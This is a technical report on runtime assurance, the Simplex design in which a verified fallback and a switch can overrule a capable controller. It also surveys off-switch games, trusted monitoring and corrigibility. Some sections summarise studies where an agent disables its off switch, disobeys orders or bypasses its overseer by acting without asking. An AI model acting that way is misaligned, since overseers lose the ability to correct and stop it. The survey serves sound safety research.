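# Who holds authority when a capable agent and a conservative fallback disagree

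## A capable controller, a trusted fallback and a switch

Runtime assurance is a way of operating a machine with a controller whose safety nobody has proved. A second, simpler controller stands by, and switching logic selects from moment to moment which one controls the machine. Engineers use it in aircraft, cars, spacecraft and walking robots. Its original form, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s.

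Suppose a neural network trained on recordings of human drivers controls a car's speed and steering on a city street. A delivery van has stopped in the lane ahead, and the network outputs a command to maintain speed. It may be about to change lanes, or it may have failed to detect the van. The car also has a much cruder controller that can only brake in a straight line, and that controller would stop the car. The car cannot follow both commands, so its designers need a rule, fixed in advance, for which one reaches the wheels.

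### The parts and their names

The *state* of the car is the set of numbers that describes it at one moment: its position, speed and heading, and the distance to the van. A *controller* is anything that takes in the state and returns an action. It can be a program, a circuit or a person. Machine-learning researchers call a controller a *policy*, especially when it is trained rather than written by hand.

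The *safe set* contains every state that meets every safety requirement. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) writes each requirement as a function φ(x) of the state x that must stay at or above zero. For two aircraft that must keep at least 30 metres apart in formation, φ(x) is the distance between them in metres minus 30. The tutorial uses "constraint set" for what this report calls the safe set, and "safe set" for a smaller set.

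Designers choose the requirements. Most work on driving has dealt with avoiding collisions and keeping the car on the drivable part of the road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead tests whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) required that a small ground rover never hit a stationary obstacle or run out of power.

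The neural network in the car is the *capable controller*, which performs well but has not been shown to be safe. The braking routine is the *fallback*, a weaker controller that acts when the capable one is not allowed to. The *switch* selects which of them acts at each step, and the part of it that estimates how dangerous the present state or proposed action is is called the *monitor*. Papers also call the capable controller the advanced, primary or high-performance controller, the fallback the baseline, backup or high-assurance controller, and the switch the decision module. In the classic design, as Phan and colleagues describe it, engineers certify the fallback and the switch before the system runs but do not need to certify the capable controller.

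The capable controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with this incident. In their scheme the pilot is the primary controller, who is skilled and flexible but cannot be verified.

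### One control cycle

Controllers of this kind run in a loop, often many times a second. On each pass, the capable controller proposes an action u. The monitor uses a model F of the machine to predict the state x′ = F(x, u) that this action would produce from the present state x. It then checks whether x′ lies in the *recoverable set*, the states from which the fallback can keep the machine in the safe set from then on. If x′ is in the recoverable set, the switch passes the proposed action on unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the fallback's action instead.

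For example, suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second and braking slows it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. The loop runs ten times a second, so the car covers one metre per cycle. When the van is 11.5 metres away, the network proposes to hold speed. That would leave 10.5 metres, which is enough to stop, so the switch allows it. One cycle later the network proposes the same thing, but that would leave only 9.5 metres, so the switch brakes and the car stops half a metre short of the van.

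The check has to finish before the next action is due, which favors simple tests. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built a Simplex system for a path-following wheeled robot whose capable controller had learned by imitating examples. They did the most demanding calculations at design time. While the robot ran, the switch needed 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, less than a tenth of the time available in each cycle.

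An agent built on a language model fits the same loop. The model proposes tool calls, such as a command to run on a computer or a message to send, and ordinary software executes them. A check can sit between the proposal and the execution, in the same position as the car's switch.

### Where the design came from

Simplex began as an answer to a problem in factories. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), a report from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes a plant whose research department had found a way to improve both yield and quality. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to change the code had brought down the whole process and cost thousands of dollars.

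The usual protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. Every copy has the same design errors, so voting doesn't protect against them. Voting also creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old version outvotes the new one, however good the new one is. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

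Their solution was to stop comparing the controllers' outputs. One controller runs the plant while the others monitor whether the plant stays within its stated requirements. As long as it does, the controller in charge may act as differently from the others as its programmers like. If it doesn't, a majority of the monitoring controllers can remove the one in charge. The report compares this to infant formula, which differs from breast milk but still meets a baby's basic nutritional needs. The institute demonstrated the approach with a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless a controller keeps correcting it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they wanted at the application level. According to the report, their changes could improve the control of the pendulum but could not make it worse.

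Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, presented the idea to control engineers, again as a way to change software safely without stopping the plant. They derived the logic that picks a controller in each sampling period, and they detected faults from how the physical system's state changed over time. In a conference paper, *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), they applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

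In 2001 Lui Sha, who had worked on all of these, turned the design into a general principle in the article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". By then the capable side could include techniques that engineers had little hope of verifying. Foo's slides on the article give neural networks as the example. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

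*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this arrangement with the task of sorting a list, where correct order is critical and speed is merely desirable. A programmer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange items but never add, delete or alter them. A quick pass then checks whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that this also holds if a person does the fast sorting.

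### Four powers in one word

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, say that such a loop separates "capability" from "authority". The learned controller contributes the skill, but it has authority over the machine only while the monitor finds that the conditions for that authority are met. That is a good description, but "authority" can mean at least four things: the power to act now, to take control, to give it back, and to set the rule for the other three. Taking control from the capable controller is the *forward switch*, and returning it is the *return switch*.

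In the car with the van ahead, the network drives for nearly the whole trip, but the switch can take control away from it. Designers can let the switch give control back as well, or they can reserve that decision for a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe systems that stay with the fallback until a human operator has assessed the problem. Engineers and regulators, who are not in the car, set the rule for switching. So a network that does all but a few seconds of the driving may hold only the power to drive, and others can take that power away at any moment.

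Emergency braking in ordinary cars divides the powers differently, because the capable controller is the driver. The 2020 text of UN Regulation No. 152, which the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) publishes for passenger cars and light vans, requires a system that detects a likely forward collision, warns the driver and brakes if the driver does not respond. The system can take control without the driver's permission, but the driver can take it back at any time through a conscious action, such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor. These powers are set by the regulation rather than by the driver or the system.

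Auto GCAS divides authority more finely. The system starts the recovery and ends it as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre, start one by hand or turn the system off. Pilots can also choose between a normal setting and one with smaller safety margins for low flying, which gives them a little control over the rule for when the system takes over.

### Disagreement and danger

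Two controllers disagree when they would act differently in the same state. By that definition, the network and the braking routine disagreed both before and after the van came into view, because a controller that can only brake differs from any controller driving to a destination. The F-16 version of Auto GCAS also has a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull at five times the force of gravity. It intervenes when the predicted path of that recovery, plus a margin, would meet the terrain. If it intervened whenever its manoeuvre differed from the pilot's, the pilot couldn't fly the aircraft, because normal flight rarely calls for that manoeuvre.

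Agreement between the controllers is also weak evidence that they are right. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, both may keep the car at full speed towards a van that neither has detected.

The switch therefore has to test for danger, which Sha explains is also easier to test than correctness. A program can check whether a list is in order, but often nothing can check whether a steering command is correct, because that depends on what happens later and on what the alternatives were. However, the monitor can calculate whether the machine would still be within the limits of stability after the command. The switch always rejects a command that might lead to instability and gives any other command, in Sha's phrase, "the benefit of doubt". Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.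 The normal controller may fly the aircraft in its own way as long as it stays within the conditions in which the secondary one could keep the aircraft stable.

Disagreement between the two controllers can still be a clue that the new one is faulty. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi noted in 1995 that when a plant is far from its target, any reasonable controller will push hard in the same direction, so a new controller that does something else in that situation deserves suspicion. They offered this comparison as an optional diagnostic, in addition to the requirements on the plant itself.

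A monitor that estimates danger can make two kinds of error. A *needless handover* is a forward switch when the capable controller would have done no harm, as when the car brakes for a shadow. A *missed handover* is a failure to make a forward switch when the situation needed one. The designer has to decide how much of each to tolerate, and the answer depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors with Auto GCAS. Lift doors should practically never fail to detect a person in the way, but they may reopen for nothing now and then. With Auto GCAS, an unnecessary recovery interrupts a military mission, and the tolerable rate of false alarms is very low.

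## Why the weaker party is given the last word

The braking routine in the car cannot steer, overtake or find an address, yet it can overrule a network that does all of these. Four premises support this arrangement:

1. Engineers can establish that the fallback is safe, and they cannot establish this for the capable controller.
2. A missed handover costs far more than a needless one.
3. The switch can detect danger while there is still time to act.
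4. The fallback is safe from the state in which it takes over.

If all four premises are true, the fallback should act whenever the switch detects danger, even if the capable controller is nearly always right. Later sections test the last two, which depend on timing and on the fallback's faults (some fallbacks have caused accidents). The first two can be examined without considering a particular machine.

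### Proof and cost

The argument depends mainly on how much worse a missed handover is than a needless one. Suppose a missed handover causes a loss of M, a needless one causes a loss of N, and the monitor estimates the probability of harm as p. Leaving the capable controller in charge has an expected loss of pM, while handing over to a fallback that prevents the harm has an expected loss of (1 − p)N. Handing over is therefore better whenever p is above N/(N + M). If a crash is 999 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, that threshold is one in a thousand, so the switch should brake even for a command that is 99.5% likely to be harmless. Most handovers under this rule will be needless, but the expected loss is still lower than if the capable controller were always left in charge.

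A critic can reply that the more capable controller is often also the safer one. It responds to more of the scene and may have driven millions of kilometres, while the proof about the fallback covers only a mathematical model of the car. Needless handovers also do harm. If the monitor flags a thousand harmless states for every dangerous one, and a crash is only five hundred times as harmful as a stop, the fallback does more harm than good.

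The critic's arithmetic is right, but it supports raising the threshold. The probability of harm in those flagged states is about one in a thousand, which is below the formula's threshold of about one in five hundred, so the switch should have left the network in control.

The driving record is weaker evidence than it looks. By a common statistical rule of thumb, n trials without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 3/n. Ten thousand trips without a crash are therefore compatible with a rate of about three crashes per ten thousand trips, assuming later trips resemble the earlier ones. A proof covers every state that meets its assumptions, including states no trip has reached, and engineers can usually check the assumptions behind a very simple controller. The fallback only has to be safer in the states where the switch activates it.

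This reply fails when nobody can write an adequate model of the machine and its surroundings, because the fallback then has no proof either. Designers would need some other reason to trust the fallback.

### Three reasons to trust a fallback

Verification gives the strongest assurance. If the model is accurate and the handover happens inside the recoverable set, the machine stays in the safe set whatever the capable controller did beforehand. But this assurance covers only the requirements that somebody wrote down. For example, a proof that the rover built by Phan and colleagues never hits a stationary obstacle doesn't cover a dog that runs in front of it.

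A designer may instead trust a fallback because it is too weak to do the harm in question. This is the usual reason for trusted monitoring, in which a small language model checks the work of a stronger one. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, cite Phuong and colleagues, who propose testing models for stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) and argue that a model that fails such tests is unlikely to scheme successfully. Such a result gives assurance against deliberate sabotage by the fallback but not against mistakes, and the same weakness makes the small model more likely to approve work it cannot follow.

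The last reason, which applies to people, is accountability. A supervisor who must answer for the result has a motive to take care, and anyone harmed has somebody to hold responsible. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a legal view that a superior with direct power to intervene should be liable when the subordinate cannot pay for the damage. It adds that legal specialists increasingly want liability to depend on how much control the superior really had, so that a director who oversees a few subsidiaries would bear more of it than one who oversees many. This kind of accountability settles who pays afterwards, but it makes harm less likely only if the supervisor can recognise the danger in time to stop it.

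These assurances do not substitute for one another. A safety case that treats "human in the loop" and a verified braking routine as the same sort of protection is mistaken, because the first establishes who is to blame if something goes wrong, while the second establishes how the machine will physically behave.

### The off-switch game

In the Simplex design, the capable controller cannot interfere with the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines a robot that can disable its own off switch. A robot with a fixed goal generally has a reason to do so, because it cannot reach the goal once switched off. As co-author Stuart Russell had put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The paper looks for conditions under which a robot would do better to leave the switch working.

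The game has one robot, one human and one possible action. The robot moves first. It can take the action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's objective is to maximise the human's payoff, but it has only a probability distribution over U. The human knows U, though she could not have written her preferences down fully in advance.

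Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits and the human never errs, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting yields 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Waiting is best even though the action is probably good, because the human's decision reflects information the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

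Suppose the human errs at rate e in both directions. She allows the good action with probability 1 − e, which contributes 8(1 − e), and the bad one with probability e, which contributes −4e. Waiting then yields 8 − 12e, which is more than the 4 from acting only while e is below one third. At e = ½ her decision is a coin toss, so her veto carries no information and waiting yields only 2.

The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the less human error it should tolerate. If the probability that the action is good rises from 0.8 to 0.99, acting yields 9.7 and waiting yields 9.9 − 10.1e, so waiting is better only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. If the robot is certain, any human error makes waiting worse. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The task is clear and the passenger's judgement is poor, so the car should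 not give the toddler an off switch.

Real overseers may err less when more is at stake. The paper models this with a human who allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more noise. With β = 10 she would wrongly stop the +10 action 27% of the time but wrongly allow the −20 action only 12% of the time, and waiting would yield about 5.4. When the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best move is

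Δ = σ²r − |μ|c

Here r is the average rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises, and c is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The advantage grows with uncertainty.

Robots designed to be as uncertain as possible were less useful in the paper's simulations, because the human gained most when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence it had. The loss from excess uncertainty also grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

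### The case against obedience

The human in the off-switch game makes a single decision, but in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a human who gives a robot a series of orders. The robot uses the orders as evidence of what she prefers, and can follow each one or do something else. They proved that the best possible robot always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational. If she isn't, the best robot sometimes disobeys, and on average it never does worse than a robot that always obeys. The less rational she is, the more the robot can gain by disobeying in the long run, but the longer it takes to learn her preferences, because her orders are noisier evidence. Their example of when a robot should disobey is a child accidentally turning on a car's manual driving mode.

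This is a serious argument against giving the weaker party the last word, but it depends on the robot having a correct model of the human. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with incorrect models. A robot whose model left out some of what the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included irrelevant extras obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Disobeying too often was the worse error, just as a missed handover is worse than a needless one, and the paper advises erring on the side of obedience for the time being.

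A robot can also test whether its model of the human's preferences is adequate. In one version of this test, the robot obeys all of its first ten orders. For each order, it checks whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would have led it to the same action. With the learning method used in the study, the inferred and ordered actions should nearly always match if the model is adequate. If they often differ, the robot continues to obey. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when its model was missing something, and just as well when nothing was missing. In effect, authority starts with the human and passes to the robot only after its model passes the test.

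Other critics doubt that uncertainty will make agents defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted that their robot has no source of information about U except the human's decision. With another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists such a source, along with overconfident agents and irrational humans, among the conditions that weaken the result. It also cites Carey's finding that an agent with wrong assumptions about the human can resist correction even within the framework meant to prevent this. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, and that even one that does might not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone when the human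 is only partly rational. The 2% example shows why uncertainty isn't sufficient.

One alternative is to make deference part of the objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this with a set of goals in strict order of priority. According to Overman and Bayati's summary, this approach does not require uncertainty about human preferences. A "corrigible" agent lets people correct it or shut it down. An off switch is not enough when the agent acts over many steps, so the definition also limits the gradual erosion of oversight and constrains any agents that the first one creates.

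These objections all concern the agent's incentives, so they don't apply to a switch that the agent cannot reach. This is a good reason to build such a switch where possible.

### When the agent has information the overseer lacks

The human in the original game knows everything relevant that the robot knows, and more. But a capable agent may well have read files or sensor data its overseer has never seen. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave each side private information and found that even an agent with the same goals as a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by bypassing her.

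In their main example an assistant has a piece of code that would delete some files. The human can see which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant can see which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

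If the assistant always waits for approval, the human's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and to agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, which removes the human's veto there, and waits only when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises by three quarters of a point to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

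The agent can always defer without loss if the human has all the relevant information it has, and it never needs to defer if it has all of hers. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting the human see the full version number instead of its first digit raises the best payoff from 1 to 4/3, but it also makes the assistant stop asking about one type of code. Slightly widening the message channel can also reduce deference, although a channel wide enough to carry everything the agent has observed lets it always defer without loss.

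The policy that bypasses the human has the highest payoff by definition, but Garber and colleagues argue that the bypass still matters because a payoff function may not capture everything people want. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice. Their model has a single round and assumes that asking does not reduce the payoff.

Overman and Bayati drop both of those assumptions. At every step of their game, the agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts or oversees. She can change the action only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee. If the agent acts without asking, nobody can stop it, so this design lacks the forward switch that Simplex depends on. They prove that under certain conditions, whenever the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the human does not lose. The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both players the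 same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. The guarantee then holds almost by definition, but it is hard to give a real agent that reward.

In the first experiment, an agent had learned a route across a grid before the researchers placed lava on it in three places. The human overseer could recognise which moves led into lava but otherwise chose at random among the safe ones. After training, the pair reached the goal without touching lava, and the overseer stepped in at about 28% of steps. Being able to recognise danger was enough, even though the overseer had no idea how to do the task.

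In the second experiment, two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human in simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones. No people took part, and the training rewards already reflected which states were risky. The result is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave if it had to discover the risk for itself, or how a tired human would answer its questions.

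An agent may also detect a danger and still not ask its supervisor. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Its next grasp would topple the stack, for an expected loss of 840. If the bracket were sound, the grasp would be worth 430. The supervisor cannot see the bracket and puts the probability of a hazard at 0.30, so she estimates the grasp is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. She would stop it only if she put the probability above about 0.34. Asking her would reduce the payoff by 100, and she would approve the grasp anyway, so the robot goes ahead without asking and the stack falls.

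Both parties have the same goal, and the supervisor reasons correctly from what she knows. The failure disappears if both understand in advance that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, because she then knows to stop the grasp whenever it asks. Tong shows that repeated rounds can also help, as the supervisor learns from outcomes and from the robot's questions. A robot that asks about everything would lose this benefit, since its questions would carry no information about the bracket.

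### The right to decide and the power to decide

Tong's supervisor has the right to stop the robot when it asks, but what happens depends on information that only the robot has. This separates what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, the right to decide, from what they call real authority, effective control over decisions.

In their model a principal, such as a company's head office, can always overrule an agent, such as a division manager. The principal has probability E of learning what the possible projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If only the agent is informed, the principal approves his proposal, because choosing blindly could easily be worse. So the agent effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e. If E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, the agent decides 81% of the time and the principal 10% of the time,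 although she has the last word on every project. In the remaining 9% neither is informed and no project goes ahead.

Aghion and Tirole find that a principal loses more real authority when she has too many subordinates to follow or when decisions are urgent. A person who has to approve the actions of many fast software agents faces both problems. In a company the loss has a benefit, because a manager who expects to be overruled less often works harder to find good projects. It is hard to see a similar benefit when the principal's job is to prevent accidents. An agent's good record can further weaken the principal's authority. The undated essay *the decision no one authored* argues that a reliable system makes deference rational and so erodes the habit of checking where checking still matters. The essay is an argument about responsibility and offers no measurements, but it fits Aghion and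 Tirole's model, in which a principal who expects good proposals has less reason to gather information of her own.

Formal authority still has some value to an overseer who knows little. One reason Aghion and Tirole give for keeping it is that the agent might otherwise impose very bad decisions in some circumstances. They also describe an arrangement in which the agent starts work without approval and the principal can stop the work later at some loss, so she steps in only when the stakes are high. The switch in a Simplex system works similarly.

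Their most useful remark for a weak overseer is in a footnote. The principal in the basic model approves whatever the agent proposes because she expects that even a project she wouldn't have chosen won't harm her. If one of the possible projects would harm her, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent gives her evidence that rules that project out. She can do this without knowing which project is best, but she must be able to check the evidence herself, since an unsupported assurance from the agent that its plan is safe wouldn't rule anything out. If the switch in the car has its own measurement of the distance to the van, it can work out whether the car can still stop, so it doesn't need to rely on anything the network reports.

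## When the fallback can still save the situation

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, one metre from a wall, has not yet broken any safety requirement, but no controller can stop it in time. Brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second every second would only bring it down to 19.7 metres per second before it hit the wall. The car stays in the safe set until impact, so a switch that waited for it to leave that set would act too late.

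The switch has to act on the recoverable set instead. Let S be the safe set, and let φ(t; x) be the state the machine reaches if it starts in state x and the fallback controls it for time t. The recoverable set is then

R = {x : φ(t; x) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0}

Every state in R is safe, because the condition includes t = 0. The fallback also never takes the machine out of R, because the rest of a safe path is also safe. For a car that brakes at a m/s² towards a stationary obstacle, a state with speed v and distance d is recoverable if v²/(2a) is no more than d. One metre from the wall, the car can be travelling at up to 3.5 metres per second.

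R depends on the fallback. A fallback that could steer around the wall as well as brake would have a larger R, and a larger R gives the capable controller more freedom. Hobbs and colleagues call the largest set that any controller could achieve the viability kernel. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues gave each robot in a group its own switch and a fallback that moves towards safer states as fast as it can. They chose that fallback partly because it lets the capable controller stay in charge more often.

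### The last cycle before braking

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. Its fallback brakes at 6 m/s², and its switch makes a decision every 0.2 seconds. If the fallback brakes now, the car needs

20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres

The forward switch belongs at 38.7 metres rather than 33.3. If the switch leaves the network in charge, the network acts for another 0.2 seconds and may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in that time. At that acceleration, the car would cover 4.04 metres and reach 20.4 m/s, and braking from that speed takes another 20.4²/12 = 34.7 metres, for a total of 38.7 metres. With an obstacle 36 metres away, a switch set at 33.3 metres would let the network accelerate, and the car would hit the obstacle at 5.7 m/s with its brakes fully on.

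The 38.7 metres assumes the worst action the network could take. A switch that checks the proposed action can let the network continue a little longer. If the network proposes holding speed, for example, the car needs only 4 + 33.3 = 37.3 metres. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues used the worst-case version, which shrinks R by the largest change possible in one control period and hands control to the fallback when the machine leaves the smaller set.

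*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) gives the rule for any machine. From a recoverable state, the switch must hand control to the fallback if the capable controller's proposed action could put the machine in an unsafe state at any time during the next control period, or in an unrecoverable state at the end of it. Under this rule, a machine that starts in a recoverable state stays safe, because each period under the capable controller ends in a recoverable state and the fallback, by definition, keeps the machine recoverable. The argument doesn't depend on how the capable controller works.

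### Regions worked out in advance

The car's braking distance has a simple formula, but most machines have no equivalent. Their designers have to find R another way or, more often, find a smaller set that they can prove lies inside it.

The original method uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns every state a number V(x) that falls while the fallback is in control, much as friction drains energy from a pendulum. If every state with V(x) below 1 is safe, then they are all recoverable, because the fallback only moves the machine to states with lower values. If the machine's equations are linear, V can take the form xᵀPx, which makes the region where V(x) is below 1 an ellipsoid. Designers find the matrix P by solving linear matrix inequalities, a standard type of optimisation problem. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), engineers have used this method for systems as complicated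 as the automated landing of an F-16.

The check at run time takes very little computation because the switch only has to evaluate one formula, but an ellipsoid rarely fits the real boundary. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a mass on a damped spring whose position x₁ and velocity x₂ must both stay between −1 and 1. They use V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂². A mass at rest at x₁ = 0.95 will swing back through the centre without breaking either limit, so the state is recoverable. But V is 1.08 there, so the switch would classify it as unrecoverable.

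Damare and colleagues use a barrier certificate, which can cover more of R. It is a function h(x) that is negative in every unsafe state, and the fallback never lets it fall from a positive value to zero. Unlike V, h does not have to show that the machine settles down. One of their methods starts from a Lyapunov region and expands it into other shapes.

Their switch predicts the value of h one control period ahead with a Taylor expansion, which extrapolates from the present value and its rates of change. It subtracts λ, the largest possible error in that prediction, and hands over control if the result is zero or less. For the car, h can be the distance to spare if braking began now, d − v²/12. When the car is travelling at 20 m/s and accelerating at 2 m/s², h falls at 26.7 m/s, or 5.33 metres in one control period, and λ is 0.05 metres. The switch therefore hands over when h is 5.39 metres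 or less, which means when d is at most 33.33 + 5.39 = 38.7 metres, the same figure as before.

The bound λ holds only while the machine stays within its operating limits, so the switch also hands control to the fallback if the machine could cross one of those limits within a single period.

Finding h takes most of the effort. Damare and colleagues implemented two methods. One works only for polynomial equations. The other trains a small neural network as a candidate for h and checks it with an exact solver, and each failed check shows where the network needs more training. They tested the design on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network, in which a different neural network controlled the voltage from a solar installation. The system stayed within its voltage limits even when they attacked this controller.

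### When the region is too small

A switch that underestimates R is still safe, because the fallback always takes over from a state it can handle, but it causes needless handovers. If the car's designers assume the brakes deliver 4 m/s² when they actually deliver 6, the forward switch moves from 38.7 to 56.1 metres, and the fallback brakes for obstacles that the network still had 17 metres to avoid. Overestimating R is dangerous because it leads to missed handovers.

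Safety alone is therefore easy to achieve. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, repeat an observation by Bak and colleagues that a switch that always selects the fallback is perfectly safe. Such a switch is also useless, because the capable agent never gets control.

The developers of Auto GCAS used a 1995 study to decide how early the system could start a recovery without being a nuisance to pilots. In the study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers decided that a recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Hobbs and colleagues also report that one pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. So a recoverable set that is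 too small can reduce safety as well as performance.

### Computing the region while the machine runs

The switch can check whether the state the proposed action would produce is recoverable without knowing all of R, by simulating the fallback from that state. The state is recoverable if the simulated machine stays safe and ends in a condition that is safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a safe place for a car or a holding circle for an aeroplane. Auto GCAS does a version of this when it predicts the path of its own pull-up. Hobbs and colleagues note that the method works better than a fixed region for high-dimensional machines and changing surroundings, but that long predictions are more sensitive to noise.

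One simulation shows one possible future. If wind, sensor noise or uncertain brakes could change the outcome, the switch needs the set of all states the machine might reach. Reachability analysis computes this set, or usually a slightly larger one, because the exact set can rarely be computed. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, the machine is safe. But the excess accumulates, because at each step the algorithm encloses a curved set in a simple shape such as a box. A long prediction can then include unsafe states that the machine could never reach, which causes needless handovers.

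Engineers long considered reachability too slow to compute while a machine runs. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) combined calculations made in advance with reachability computed during operation. For an inverted pendulum, this more than doubled the size of the verified region compared with the earlier method, and the computation ran on small embedded processors. *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes the algorithm as "anytime", meaning it produces a rough result quickly and refines it for as long as the schedule allows.

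Musau and colleagues extended this algorithm and used it on a one-tenth-scale race car. Their switch computes the region the car could reach over a short period under the capable controller's current command. If that region touches an obstacle or anywhere an opponent could be, the fallback takes over. The prediction follows the capable controller's command rather than the fallback's recovery, so it has to extend far enough ahead to leave room for that recovery. In the braking example, a one-second prediction would extend only 21 metres, and the switch would act long after the last chance to stop. The prediction would need to cover about 1.8 seconds.

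### Proofs on demand

*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a small verified region and enlarges it only where the capable controller tries to go. When a proposed action would leave the region, the system runs a reachability analysis of the fallback from the new state. If the analysis proves that the fallback is safe from there, the system adds that state and its surroundings to the region, and the capable controller stays in charge.

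If the proof fails, the fallback may be the cause, and the system tries to repair it. In the paper's simplest example, a quantity x must stay between −3 and 8, and the first proof covers −1 to 2. The capable controller tries to raise x to 4. A new proof succeeds and extends the verified region to 4. The controller next tries to raise x to 6, but the fallback has no suitable rule for that value and would let x rise past 8. The system searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the verified region, and finds that two "down" commands are enough. One more repair extends the region to 8, the limit of the safe set.

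Requirements can include deadlines too. In a test with two connected water tanks, whenever the level in the second tank fell below 0.12 metres, it had to rise to 0.3 metres within 30 units of time. One capable controller never added any water. The switch left it in charge until the last moment when the fallback could still meet the deadline.

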